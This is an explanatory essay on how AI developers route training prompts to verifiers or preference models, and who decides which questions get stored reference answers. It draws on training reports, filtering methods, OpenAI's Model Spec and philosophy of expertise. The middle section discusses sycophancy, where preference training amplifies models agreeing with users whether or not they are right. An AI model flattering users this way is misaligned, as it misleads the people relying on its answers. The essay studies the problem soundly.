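# Who decides which questions count as settled fact when AI models are trained

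## How training feedback is split between verifiers and preference models

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They acquire most of their knowledge by learning to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which includes errors, jokes and quarrels. Developers therefore add a later stage, called post-training, in which the model writes answers to prompts and receives a score for each one. Training on these scores makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely.

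Most training feedback comes from two kinds of scorer. A verifier is a program or model that checks an answer against a test, retrieved evidence or a reference answer (the stored answer that it treats as correct). A preference model is trained on people's comparisons of answers to estimate how much people would prefer a new one. Routing means deciding which of the two scores the answers to each prompt.

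Arithmetic clearly belongs with a verifier and poetry with a preference model. Questions such as whether eggs harm the heart or where a pandemic began are much harder to assign. A verifier needs a reference answer, and whoever writes it will often use the current position of a health agency or expert panel, which training then treats as fact.

### Learning from scores

Developers call the general method reinforcement learning. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on post-training, Nathan Lambert summarises the version that uses verifiers as a cycle: sample several answers to each question, adjust the model towards the correct ones, and repeat with the same questions. A training run can go through the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times. The model receives only a score, without a reason, so if "yes" earns a 1, "yes" becomes more likely, whether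 the 1 came from a proof or a clerical error.

To build a preference model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they pick. The preference model gives each answer a number, r, and training adjusts these numbers until the differences between them predict the picks. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and two answers y and y′:

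P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

When a preference model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that raters will split evenly between them. A lead of one point predicts that about 73% will pick the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of two points about 88%. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, a survey by Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), gives the training penalty for each recorded comparison as −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The penalty is small when the model scored the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and large when it scored the rejected answer higher. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so a correct answer scores well to the extent that raters tended to pick correct answers.

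A verifier that works from a reference answer follows a simpler rule, which Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, set beside the preference objective:

r(x, y) = 1 if the final answer in y matches the reference answer to x, and 0 otherwise

A verifiable reward is a score based on a program's check of the model's answer. In Lambert's example, the model works through the sum of all prime numbers below 20 and puts its result in a box. A short program extracts the boxed number, and the answer scores 1 if that number is 77. For computer code, the verifier can instead run the model's program against a set of tests, which many different programs can pass. Lambert and his co-workers first meant to call the method reinforcement learning with "ground truth" rewards, but chose "verifiable" because a test can confirm a solution that nobody has stored in advance.

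For questions of general knowledge, the verifier usually has nothing to run and can only compare the model's answer with a stored reference answer. Such questions have entered training because a second language model can now do the comparing, since it can match answers that are worded differently but mean the same thing. One pool of prompts that Yin and colleagues used came mostly from science and engineering but included some business, economics and history. A small verifier model gave 1 for a match with the reference answer, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 if it could find no final answer. Such a verifier checks only for agreement with the reference answer, so someone has to settle whether that answer is true before training starts.

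### The split in a working system

The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (StepFun Multimodal Intelligence Team, 2026) is unusually plain about how tasks are routed to different kinds of feedback. StepFun, a Chinese AI company, trained this small image-and-text model with what it calls a "bifurcated reward framework". On tasks "with accessible ground truth", answers are scored for correctness. When the model has to point at an object in a picture, the score is based on geometry; for general visual questions, another language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, verifies the answer. On open-ended tasks "where ground truth is absent", a preference model compares each answer with one from a stronger model, and penalties discourage particular faults.

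The team filtered the prompts for each stage before training, then ran the two stages one after the other. The verifier stage lasted 600 rounds and the preference stage 300, with 512 prompts per round in both. Each prompt got 16 answers in the verifier stage and 8 in the preference stage. That works out to roughly 4.9 million answers scored for correctness and 1.2 million for preference.

The StepFun team penalizes unjustified certainty on open-ended prompts, to encourage the model to express uncertainty where a question is ambiguous, but lists no such penalty for verifiable prompts. For a disputed question, the route the prompt takes can therefore determine whether the model is penalized for overconfidence, as well as what counts as a good answer.

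DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, draws similar lines. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides questions into those that fixed rules can check, those with a free-form answer and a known ground truth, and those with no definitive ground truth, such as creative writing. A question about eggs could fall into either of the last two groups, depending on whether anyone had stored an answer to it. By the time of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company had replaced the conventional preference model with a language model that grades hard-to-verify answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. This reduces the need for human comparisons but shifts some of the raters' influence to whoever writes the rubric.

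A person or a filter may sort the prompts, or the sorting may simply depend on which dataset a prompt came from. It need not involve any judgement about truth. In *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026), for instance, a small classifier estimates whether a program could check an answer to a question, but does not assess whether the supplied answer is right.

### Five prompts

The five prompts in the table differ in how they relate to a reference answer. In the middle column, a question is labelled settled if the relevant experts agree and the evidence is strong enough to close inquiry for now. It is contested if informed experts disagree or the evidence is too weak to decide. It is a value question if the answer depends on what people want or think right, even if they agree on all the facts.

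| Prompt | Kind of question | What a reference answer would rest on |
|---|---|---|
| What is 47 × 86? | Settled | A calculation that any computer can repeat (4,042) |
| Is the Earth flat? | Settled | Other people's observations and measurements |
| Does eating eggs raise the risk of heart disease? | Contested | Published studies, expert reviews, dietary guidelines |
| Did SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, come from a laboratory? | Contested | Scientific papers, official inquiries, intelligence assessments |
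| Should euthanasia be legal? | Value | No fact that would decide it |

The multiplication is the only one a verifier can check without relying on the stored answer. It can recompute the product each time, which would reveal any error in the stored answer.

During training, a program checks answers about whether the Earth is flat against a stored "no", without observing the Earth itself. Nobody sensible disputes that answer, but the person who stored it relied on reports from navigators, astronomers and pilots. Philosophers call this kind of evidence testimony. The testimony here is extremely good because it comes from a great many independent observers, some of them rivals, and anyone who doubts it can repeat a few of the observations.

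The testimony about eggs and the virus is weaker. Studies of eggs and disease follow thousands of people for years, so a private person cannot repeat them. People who eat many eggs also tend to have different diets and habits from other people, so researchers can look at the same records and disagree about how much of the difference in disease is due to eggs. The origin of SARS-CoV-2 is a single past event that no experiment can rerun. Records that might settle the question, if they exist, may be held by governments and laboratories with a stake in the answer.

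Some facts bear on whether euthanasia should be legal, such as how often doctors misjudge the time a patient has left, but two people can agree on all of them and still disagree about the law. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built this distinction into the labels of an automatic grader. Claims with substantial evidence or expert opinion on both sides count as contested. Claims that rest on faith or moral frameworks get a separate label, so the grader does not have to call them true or false.

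### Two routing errors

Suppose a developer sends the egg question to a verifier and stores "no" as the correct answer. Early in training, the model might answer "no" 60% of the time, "yes" 30% of the time, and "the evidence does not settle this" 10% of the time. "No" earns 1 and the other two answers earn 0, so each round moves the model towards "no", and the cautious answer scores no better than "yes". Using a verifier for any contested or value question rewards only one answer in the same way, as it would if a developer stored "yes" for a question about euthanasia.

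According to *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the standard reward for short factual questions gives an expression of uncertainty the same zero as a wrong answer. The resulting habit of guessing may outlast training. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), researchers gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, told them the penalty for a wrong answer, and allowed them to abstain (decline to answer). The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty rose from 1 to 100. The test does not show that verifiable rewards are the cause, since preference training can also treat abstention as unhelpful. But it does suggest that asking for caution in a prompt is not enough to make a model cautious.

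A different reward can restore some abstention. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* used a reward of 1 for an answer that was correct or openly uncertain, and 0 for a wrong one. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one factual quiz and 27.5% in a set of hard science questions. On the question about eggs, this reward would stop punishing "the evidence does not settle this", but it would still punish "yes" and never "no", because "no" is the stored answer. Shapira and colleagues treat bias in a verifiable reward as a failure of specification, since a correctly specified verifier should tell good outcomes from bad. That is reasonable for a proof or a unit test, but nobody yet knows how to write the specification for a contested question.

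The opposite mistake is to send a settled question to a preference model, which makes truth depend on what raters like. A familiar result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. If raters favour answers that affirm the user's view, those answers will also earn a higher learned reward, and Shapira and colleagues show how training can then enlarge the bias. In their idealised account, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's learned reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward answers, and then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

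Suppose a user insists on a falsehood and a model initially agrees 30% of the time. If agreement scores one point more than correction and β is 1, training raises the agreement rate to about 54%. Had the rate started at 0.1%, it would rise only to about 0.3%. The flat Earth is therefore a safer case than one might expect, because a model that is already nearly certain changes little. The risk is greater for settled questions that are less familiar, or on which many raters make the same mistake.

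The evidence is mixed on how strongly raters favour agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which matching the user's views was among the features that best predicted people's choices. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker preference for agreement. They calculated how often raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers and subtracted how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

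The differences between datasets matter at least as much as the averages. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A developer who leaves a question to "what people prefer" still chooses which people to ask and what to ask them.

Preference models can also reward correctness. Yin and colleagues trained a small model with a preference model on ordinary chat prompts, without reference answers, and its score on a standard mathematics test rose from 71.6% to 79.2%. Training on mathematics prompts with a verifier brought the score to 79.8%. They suggest that a strong preference model may encode some aspects of correctness. This is encouraging for mathematics, where a flawed step is visible on the page, but a confident wrong answer about eggs can read just as well as a right one.

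The proposals for avoiding both errors fall into five views.

- Developers should take the consensus of the relevant experts as the reference answer and let verifiers enforce it.
- Verifiers should score only what a calculation, a proof or a test can check without anyone having to trust an authority.
- Reference answers should record a degree of confidence, such as 0.7, and contested questions should have a category of their own.
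- A label should count as fact only if people who usually disagree with one another accept it.
- Developers should train models to weigh the evidence themselves instead of reproducing a stored verdict.

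## Who decides that a question has a checkable answer

All five views assume that someone has already sorted the questions. Four parties share that work. Dataset builders choose which websites and question collections to draw on. A filtering model then keeps or discards each question, because there are far too many for people to read. Annotators, the people who write, compare and label answers, decide individual cases. The people who write a behaviour specification, a company's written account of how its models should act, give the annotators their rules.

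In the published systems, the filtering model makes most of the individual decisions, so those decisions depend heavily on how a researcher worded its instruction.

### FLAME's question about Wikipedia

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), an early and very explicit example from Meta, examines why post-training often leads models to state more falsehoods, and finds two causes. Developers usually begin by training a model to imitate answers written by people. Those answers contain facts the model never learned, so imitating them trains it to make claims unsupported by what it has learned. The scores used afterwards favour long, detailed answers, which leave more room for error.

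A pilot study on biographies showed how strong the first effect could be. A small Llama 2 model scored 39.1 on a measure of the share of claims that were correct, and 55.4 when it could consult retrieved passages. Training the unaided model to prefer the answers written with those passages over its own lowered its score to 23.5. When the researchers instead ranked the model's own answers by accuracy and trained it to prefer the more accurate ones, it scored 41.6.

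Factual prompts therefore needed different treatment from creative ones, so the team needed a way to tell them apart. They showed each prompt to a version of Llama 2 they had trained themselves and asked it to answer yes or no: "do you need the factual knowledge from Wikipedia?" The model marked 1,013 of the 3,200 starting prompts, which came from the Open Assistant collection, as fact-based and the other 2,187 as not.

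Whether a prompt was marked "yes" (fact-based) or "no" changed two stages of the training. In the imitation stage, the model learned from human answers to the "no" prompts and from its own earlier answers to the "yes" prompts. In the next stage, every prompt produced pairs of better and worse answers, ranked by how well they followed the instruction. Only the "yes" prompts also produced pairs ranked by accuracy. To rank those, a program split each answer into single claims, retrieved passages from a 2021 copy of Wikipedia, and had another model label each claim true or false.

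Lin and colleagues published ten examples of the sorting, of which these are eight.

| Marked as fact-based | Marked as not fact-based |
|---|---|
| Information about the Commodore 64, a home computer | How a child would feel after falling over |
| Solving a cubic equation by Cardano's method | A story about a pig that goes to the moon |
| A brief history of coffee | Whether the internet's focus on engagement causes most of its problems |
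| The significance of the American Revolution, including its relevance today | What went into the model's own creation |

Most of these rows are sensible, but the last two are odd. How significant the American Revolution was, and how relevant it remains, is partly a matter of judgement. Researchers can collect evidence on whether the pursuit of engagement does most of the internet's damage, since that is partly a question of cause and effect. The question about the model's creation has a true answer, which Meta's engineers knew but Wikipedia may not have contained. One can check a solution to the cubic equation by substituting it back into the equation.

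The Wikipedia test measures whether an encyclopedia would help in writing an answer. This is reasonable given the aim, which was to reduce invented dates and names. But an encyclopedia also helps with contested questions, such as those about eggs and heart disease, and with many value questions, such as those about euthanasia law. A "yes" therefore does not establish that a question is settled, yet the claim checker that follows can only return true or false.

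Lin and colleagues tested the classifier by its effect on the finished model. Without it, the model from the imitation stage was slightly less accurate on biographies (48.4 against 49.5) and less helpful. In the later stage, checking facts on every prompt raised the biography score from 45.0 to 46.8, but a judge then preferred the model's answers to a baseline's 46.8% of the time, down from 51.7%. The sorting therefore helped, mainly by keeping answers helpful on prompts where accuracy mattered less. The team does not report comparing the yes-or-no labels with human judgement.

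They did find signs of trouble when they applied the same idea to single sentences. The model had to pick out the sentences in an answer that contained factual knowledge from Wikipedia, and only those went to the claim checker. Accuracy on biographies fell from 45.0 to 42.9, and the team suspected that the model was too unreliable as a classifier. In one answer about the American Revolution, it labeled as factual a sentence saying that the Revolution's ideals still inspire people around the world but not one calling the Revolution a reminder that ordinary people can make a difference, though it is hard to see what rule would separate the two.

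### What the reproduction found

FLAME's main result was that its full method raised the biography score by 5.6 points over standard training without reducing helpfulness. In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues reported the first independent attempt to reproduce it, along with four later methods, in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* Meta had not released the code or the models that supplied the scores, so the team rebuilt the pipeline and retrained all four versions of the 70-billion-parameter model.

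The gain in accuracy replicated but was smaller, at 2.6 points. The claim about helpfulness did not replicate, since a judge preferred FLAME's answers to the standard model's only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original. The replacement scoring models and the newer judge may each explain part of the gap, but Amatya and colleagues could not separate the causes with a single training run.

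They also trained a smaller and more recent model, Llama 3.1 8B, with each of the five methods and compared the results on the same tests. FLAME did not significantly change the model's accuracy on either of two short-answer quizzes or the share of supported claims in its longer answers. On TruthfulQA, one of the quizzes, it scored 42.4%, against 41.6% for the untreated model. This comparison puts FLAME at a slight disadvantage. Its central idea is that a model should learn from its own answers, but to save work, the smaller model learned from answers that the older Llama 2 had written.

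The reproduction also gives some indication of how stable the sorting is. Lin and colleagues used their classifier to pick the fact-based prompts from AlpacaEval, a standard set of 805 instructions, and it picked 241. The rebuilt classifier picked 253 from the same set. The totals are close, but they do not show how much the two lists overlap, and at least 12 prompts must have changed category because a slightly different model classified them.

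Amatya and colleagues checked claims from biographies against web search results, then rechecked them against each subject's Wikipedia article. The passages retrieved from the article supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. For methods that wrote long answers, the share of supported claims fell by around twenty percentage points, and FLAME moved from slightly below the untreated model to slightly above it. Their verifier gives a true claim without retrieved support the same label as a false one. So whoever picks the source of evidence decides whether a large share of claims can pass.

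### Filters that look for short answers

Later projects sorted questions for a different reason. They wanted many prompts that verifiers could check, and most of what people ask online has no short answer that a program could match. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) began with about 5 million items that an earlier project had collected from question-and-answer sites such as StackExchange and from educational websites. They went back to the original pages and dropped every question without a clearly identifiable answer written by a person. Then they used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to extract the questions with clearly verifiable short answers. About 1 million remained, in subjects that included finance, the social sciences and the humanities.

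A second Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, labelled the subject and difficulty of each question, and the team removed the easier mathematics questions. Gemini also attempted every question eight times. The team discarded questions where no attempt matched the stored answer, because they were probably ambiguous or garbled, and questions where all eight matched, because they were too easy. This left about 230,000 questions.

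The eight attempts work well for physics problems, but they have an awkward effect on contested questions. Suppose that Gemini gives the stored answer with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The question then survives with probability:

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

If Gemini almost always agrees with the stored answer (p = 0.99) or almost always disagrees (p = 0.01), the question has about an 8% chance of staying in the set. If Gemini is evenly split, the chance is over 99%. We would hope to see an even split on a hard problem that a model can only sometimes solve, but we might also see one on the egg question if the model's training text left the answer unsettled. The filter cannot distinguish these cases. It will also usually discard a question as noise when the stored answer is right but the model consistently gives a different one.

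Ma and colleagues require a human-written answer, which they regard as a sign that people have verified it. The authority behind a reference answer is therefore whoever posted the solution on the website. That is usually good enough for a textbook chemistry exercise, since other readers can rework it. It is a weaker guarantee in the social sciences, where a short answer may record what one course taught in one year.

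Ma and colleagues tested their small verifier on 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had accepted. The verifier agreed with Gemini 78.7% of the time, compared with 22.2% for a conventional rule-based program. Both figures measure agreement with another model about whether two answers mean the same thing. The team reports no human audit of the earlier step, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro decided that a question was verifiable. Their other evidence is that a 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.9% on MMLU-Pro, a broad examination, when trained on the full range of subjects, and 56.9% when trained on mathematics alone. That is a good argument for wide coverage, but a few thousand contested questions stored as fact would hardly affect an exam score.

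### Two ways for a question to fail

A question can be unsuitable because its meaning is unclear or because the available evidence does not determine the answer. In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a filter that records these faults separately. They train models to reason about images, using 600,000 examples from 59 existing datasets.

People made the first selection. The team started with more than 250 candidate datasets and used simple rules to drop those that were too small, had poor images or consisted of questions with only two possible answers, which a model can guess. They then inspected about 50 examples from each remaining dataset. They kept a dataset only if its error rate was below 5% and each question allowed a single answer that the scoring program could handle.

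Checking fifty examples is enough to catch a bad dataset, but not a mediocre one. If a dataset can pass with up to two errors in the fifty, one with 10% of its labels wrong will still pass about one time in nine.

A large Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, then checked each question for five problems and flagged any it found. A single flag normally removed the question. Three of the flags cover language, whether the image is relevant, and whether the image supports the numerical precision demanded. The ambiguity flag marks questions that are vague or unclear about what they refer to. The verifiability flag marks questions without one objectively checkable answer in the visible image, either because they call for outside knowledge, speculation or prediction, or because several answers are equally plausible.

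Two of the published examples show the difference. One question, about a photograph of a cemetery, asks what year "the place in this image" was created, and the stored answer is 1832. The picture shows gravestones, crosses and a round tower, so 1832 could be the date of any of them. Another question asks which collection a painting belongs to. That question is clear and has a correct answer, but the picture doesn't show it.

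This scheme is more careful than a single yes or no, and it would also work for text. "Are eggs bad for you?" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify how many eggs, for whom, or compared with what. Even after someone specifies all that, the evidence may not settle the question. A filter with a single flag would not show whether the problem calls for a better question or better evidence.

Sarch and colleagues had to relax the standard, however, to keep one group of questions. Some of their datasets test general knowledge, such as the identity of a landmark or a public figure, and these questions cannot be answered from the image alone. For this group, they told the model not to object to outside knowledge. These are also the questions whose reference answers rest on testimony.

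The team supports the flags with worked examples and with the scores of models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. Filtering the questions raised scores by 1.9 points on spatial tasks and 0.5 on general knowledge, but lowered them by 1.8 points in science and mathematics and 0.6 in locating and counting objects. The team kept the filter because, they say, it generally removes ambiguous examples from noisy data. The changes in score don't show whether the flags were right, because a filter can remove bad questions and still leave the model with less practice.

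### Checking the filter itself

At least one team has checked its filters directly. For *BIG-MATH*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) cut a pool of more than 640,000 mathematics problems down to about 200,000, and added 47,000 that they had rewritten from multiple-choice form. They looked at samples of what each filter accepted and rejected, corrected the filter, and repeated this until its precision and recall both reached at least 90%. Precision is the share of flagged problems that deserved the flag, and recall is the share of problems deserving the flag that received it.

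These filters detect multiple-choice problems, proofs, yes-or-no questions and problems in several parts. This is easier than detecting contested questions, because two people who look at the same problem will nearly always agree on whether it has one of these forms. For most of their sources, Albalak and colleagues kept a problem only if a Llama model reached the stored answer at least once in several attempts. They did not claim to have verified every stored answer, and they acknowledged that an answer might pass because it reflects a common mistake.

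The egg question would probably fail the filters of both BIG-MATH and Vero, but only because its answer is yes or no. If it instead asked by what percentage eating an egg a day changes the risk of heart disease, it would have a short numerical answer that is hard to guess. It would then seem very well suited to a verifier, even though the answer would be just as contested.

A team auditing a filter for contested questions would need people who can recognise such questions. They would have to judge separately whether a question is clear, whether a program can match an answer to it, and whether the evidence settles it. The existing filters tend to combine these three judgements.

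### The rules for annotators

Annotators have guidance for making these judgements. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from May 2024, announced the company's behaviour specification and described it as guidance for the researchers and "AI trainers" who work on learning from human feedback. The specification's default rules included "Assume an objective point of view" and "Express uncertainty". OpenAI evidently did not think it had solved the problem of objectivity, since it asked the public for feedback on "how factuality should be determined".

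The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, introduced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, placed more weight on intellectual freedom and sorted questions by type. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should rely on evidence from reliable scientific sources. On a question of preference, it should give context and describe different perspectives. On most moral questions, such as the ethics of euthanasia, it should explain the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a side. It may still say plainly that something is wrong when there is a clear moral consensus.

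This rule is close to the distinction between settled questions and value questions, and it gives annotators much more guidance than the Wikipedia test. It helps least with factual questions that are still disputed. Whether eggs harm the heart is a factual question, so the rule directs the model to reliable scientific sources, but those sources disagree. An annotator can follow the advice to express uncertainty, but must first decide whether the disagreement is real, and knowing that the question is factual does not help with that.

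The rule also governs how a model should talk, which is separate from how a developer scores it in training. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the objective point of view among the user-level rules, so a user can ask the model to drop it and argue one side. Users can't override a reference answer in this way.

OpenAI has since moved further from detailed rules. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), the company wrote that it did not want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains how OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency, and retired much of the detailed advice on style. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement for cases their instructions don't cover. Part of the sorting of borderline questions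 therefore moves from the specification to the model, whose judgement comes from earlier training.

### How well people tell fact from opinion

The best-known evidence on whether people can tell factual statements from opinions is *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (Pew Research Center, 2018). Pew showed 5,035 American adults five factual statements and five opinions. It defined a factual statement as one that objective evidence could prove or disprove, and told people to classify each statement whether or not they thought it was accurate, which is nearly the same task a filtering model has.

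In a Pew survey, only 26% of people classified all five factual statements correctly, and 35% classified all five opinions correctly. Most got at least three out of five right in each set, which Pew described as only a little better than guessing. Errors also varied by party. The statement that Barack Obama was born in the United States is as checkable as any in the survey, yet 89% of Democrats and only 63% of Republicans called it factual. People who wrongly called a factual statement an opinion tended to disagree with it, which suggests that many were reporting what they believed instead of what evidence could show.

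Pew also included two statements that it considered borderline and left out of these scores. One was that voter fraud has undermined the results of American elections. Evidence is relevant to that claim, but the claim is too vague for evidence alone to settle. Even professional survey designers writing their own examples needed a third category for statements that were neither clearly factual nor clearly opinion.

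Mettler and Mondak (2024) later found similar results in *Fact-opinion differentiation*. They asked Americans to sort twelve statements into facts and opinions, and nearly half did no better than chance. The more hostile people felt towards the other party, the more they tended to see their own side's statements as facts and the other side's as opinions. So if a developer recruited annotators mainly from one political camp, the annotators' errors would not cancel out.

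Both studies tested members of the public, who had no training and little reason to take care, on political statements. Careful annotators with written rules and the evidence in front of them should do better, and the reproduction by Amatya and colleagues is a small test of how much better. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims from model answers, using up to ten search results for each. They could mark a claim as supported, not supported, or impossible to judge from the evidence.

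Both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 items an automatic extractor had produced for checking were not claims at all. They agreed 78% of the time on whether the web evidence supported a claim. Cohen's kappa was 0.50, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The claims were mostly plain statements about people's lives, and the annotators only had to compare each one with the text beside it.

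The 78% figure includes "cannot tell" under "not supported" because the automatic verifiers have no third category. Where the two annotators agreed with each other, they also agreed with the verifier on 97% of the claims it accepted, but on only 65% of those it rejected.

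## The case for using expert consensus as the reference answer

If careful annotators often disagree about whether a web page supports a simple claim, a developer can't reasonably ask them to decide how eggs affect the heart. The obvious alternative is to find out what specialists agree on and store that as the reference answer.

Nobody can personally check more than a small fraction of the facts a model has to handle, so most reference answers will rest on testimony whatever the developer does. Specialists have seen more of the evidence than anyone else and have good reason to look for each other's mistakes. If the developer leaves every disputed question open, the model will treat some settled matters as unsettled and mislead its users.

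The careful form of this view is also limited to questions on which experts have reached a consensus. Where there is no consensus, Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, advises the public to suspend judgement, and a developer who followed that advice would store no reference answer.

### How an outsider can recognise an expert

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs in a field, many more than most people have, and the skill to find true answers to new questions. By that definition, it obviously makes sense to follow experts. But they are hard to recognise, because people can have the reputation without the knowledge, and a developer choosing between two health agencies is usually a novice with no opinions in the field to test the agencies' claims against.

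Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, credentials and third-party ratings, signs of interest or bias, and past record. Novices can seldom judge the arguments on their merits, though they may notice that one side answers every point and the other does not. Past record may be the best evidence. Hardly anyone in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether there is one. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, she must know something that other people don't, and the students she trains probably know it too.

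Doctors build up a record of this kind when their patients recover. Nutrition researchers have a more limited one, because nobody sees whether eating eggs contributed to a particular heart attack.

Counting experts is easier than checking their records, and Goldman shows when the count is worth something. Suppose that X and Y both accept a hypothesis H. The strength of their joint support is a ratio, which measures how much more likely they were to accept H if it is true than if it is false:

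[P(X accepts H | H true) / P(X accepts H | H false)] × [P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, H true) / P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, H false)]

If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so Y adds nothing. Y still adds nothing if Y copies X only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Y adds weight only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

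If an expert accepts 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones, that expert's agreement multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by 4, which raises an even chance to 80%. Agreement among ten such experts who reached their views independently multiplies the odds by more than a million. If nine of them are repeating the first, their agreement multiplies the odds by only 4. So ten health agencies with the same position on eggs may give a developer no more evidence than one, because they may all be relying on one committee's report.

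Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. The principle might fail when followers choose carefully whom to follow, because the size of a following is then some evidence of the leader's reliability. Goldman also considered the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that novices should presume that opinions are independent until they learn otherwise, but he rejected it because people in one field often take their views from the same third person.

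### Checking for a consensus from outside

Anderson is more optimistic than Goldman that outsiders can tell whom to trust. For scientific questions, she sets out tests meant for someone with a high-school education and a web browser, which require no judgement of the science itself.

She judges expertise by ranking people, with the general public at the bottom, scientists in other fields above them, and active researchers and leaders in the field at the top. She counts conflicts of interest, past dishonesty and misleading use of data against a person's honesty. Her third test is whether people answer their critics. For example, someone may claim that there are no transitional fossils, and a palaeontologist may respond by describing the series that leads from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale. If the first person only repeats the claim, a listener who knows no palaeontology can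 see that they haven't answered the objection.

The outsider then looks for agreement among the people who pass, using reviews of published research, surveys of specialists, and statements by scientific academies. Anderson tried this on human-caused climate change with little more than Wikipedia and the pages it linked to. One survey found that 97% of climatologists actively publishing on the subject thought human activity contributes significantly to warming. An opposing petition had 31,072 signatures, but only 3,697 of the signers claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth science.

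Climate change is an easy case, as a critic pointed out to Anderson. A similar search on supply-side economics turns up a lot of terminology but no clear report of a consensus. Anderson blames the lack of accessible sources and thinks knowledgeable citizens should provide them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about novices who face conflicting experts, although it accepts that judging the issue for themselves is even less promising. A developer has more time and money than the lay citizens Anderson writes about, and can pay a specialist to report on the state of a field. But the tests work best where the agreement is already plain, which is where developers need the least help.

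### When a settled question looks open

Anderson's article also describes how labeling a settled question "contested" can do harm. Many American newspapers followed a norm of balance, so a reporter who quoted a climate scientist also quoted someone who disagreed. In one analysis, nearly 60% of climate articles in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* suggested uncertainty about whether warming was happening or what caused it, compared with 9% in newspapers from New Zealand and Finland. Another study found that people who saw balanced reports were less likely to believe in warming, apparently because they concluded that scientists had not reached a consensus.

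This is false balance. Such an article can mislead even if every sentence it quotes is accurate, because it implies that the two sides have comparable support. These studies date from 2010 or earlier and concern newspapers, but a chatbot that gave both sides of every question would imply the same thing to far more people.

Schools faced this problem long before AI developers did. A teacher can teach an issue directively, steering pupils towards one answer, or nondirectively, setting out the arguments and leaving the conclusion open. *What is a controversial issue?* (2012) states the rule that teachers should teach settled issues directively and controversial ones nondirectively. Storing a reference answer is very close to directive teaching.

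In 2008 the philosopher of education Michael Hand defended an "epistemic criterion" for telling controversial questions from settled ones. By this criterion, a question is controversial if people can hold opposing views on it without being unreasonable. If the evidence and arguments are decisive, teachers should present the answer as settled, however many people reject it. His main reason is that education should teach children to believe things on good grounds, and a teacher who presents a settled question as open hides how strong the grounds are.

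Hand rejects two rival rules. Under the behavioural criterion, a question is controversial if enough people disagree about it. That threshold is hard to set, and a small group of persistent Holocaust deniers could turn a documented event into an open question. Under the political criterion, schools teach as settled whatever follows from a liberal democracy's shared values, for instance that slavery is wrong, and leave the rest open. That rule has some appeal for moral questions, but shared values cannot determine whether a vaccine works.

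A developer who routes prompts by how much people argue about them online is using the behavioural criterion, perhaps without noticing. The epistemic criterion would send questions about whether the Earth is flat to a verifier, but not questions about eggs. Hand applies it to moral questions too, so in principle a moral claim supported by decisive arguments could have a reference answer. Reasonable people differ on the legality of euthanasia, so there the criterion gives the same result as treating it as a value question.

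The criterion for counting a question as settled concerns the evidence, but a teacher or annotator usually cannot weigh that evidence and has to take expert agreement as a sign of what it supports.

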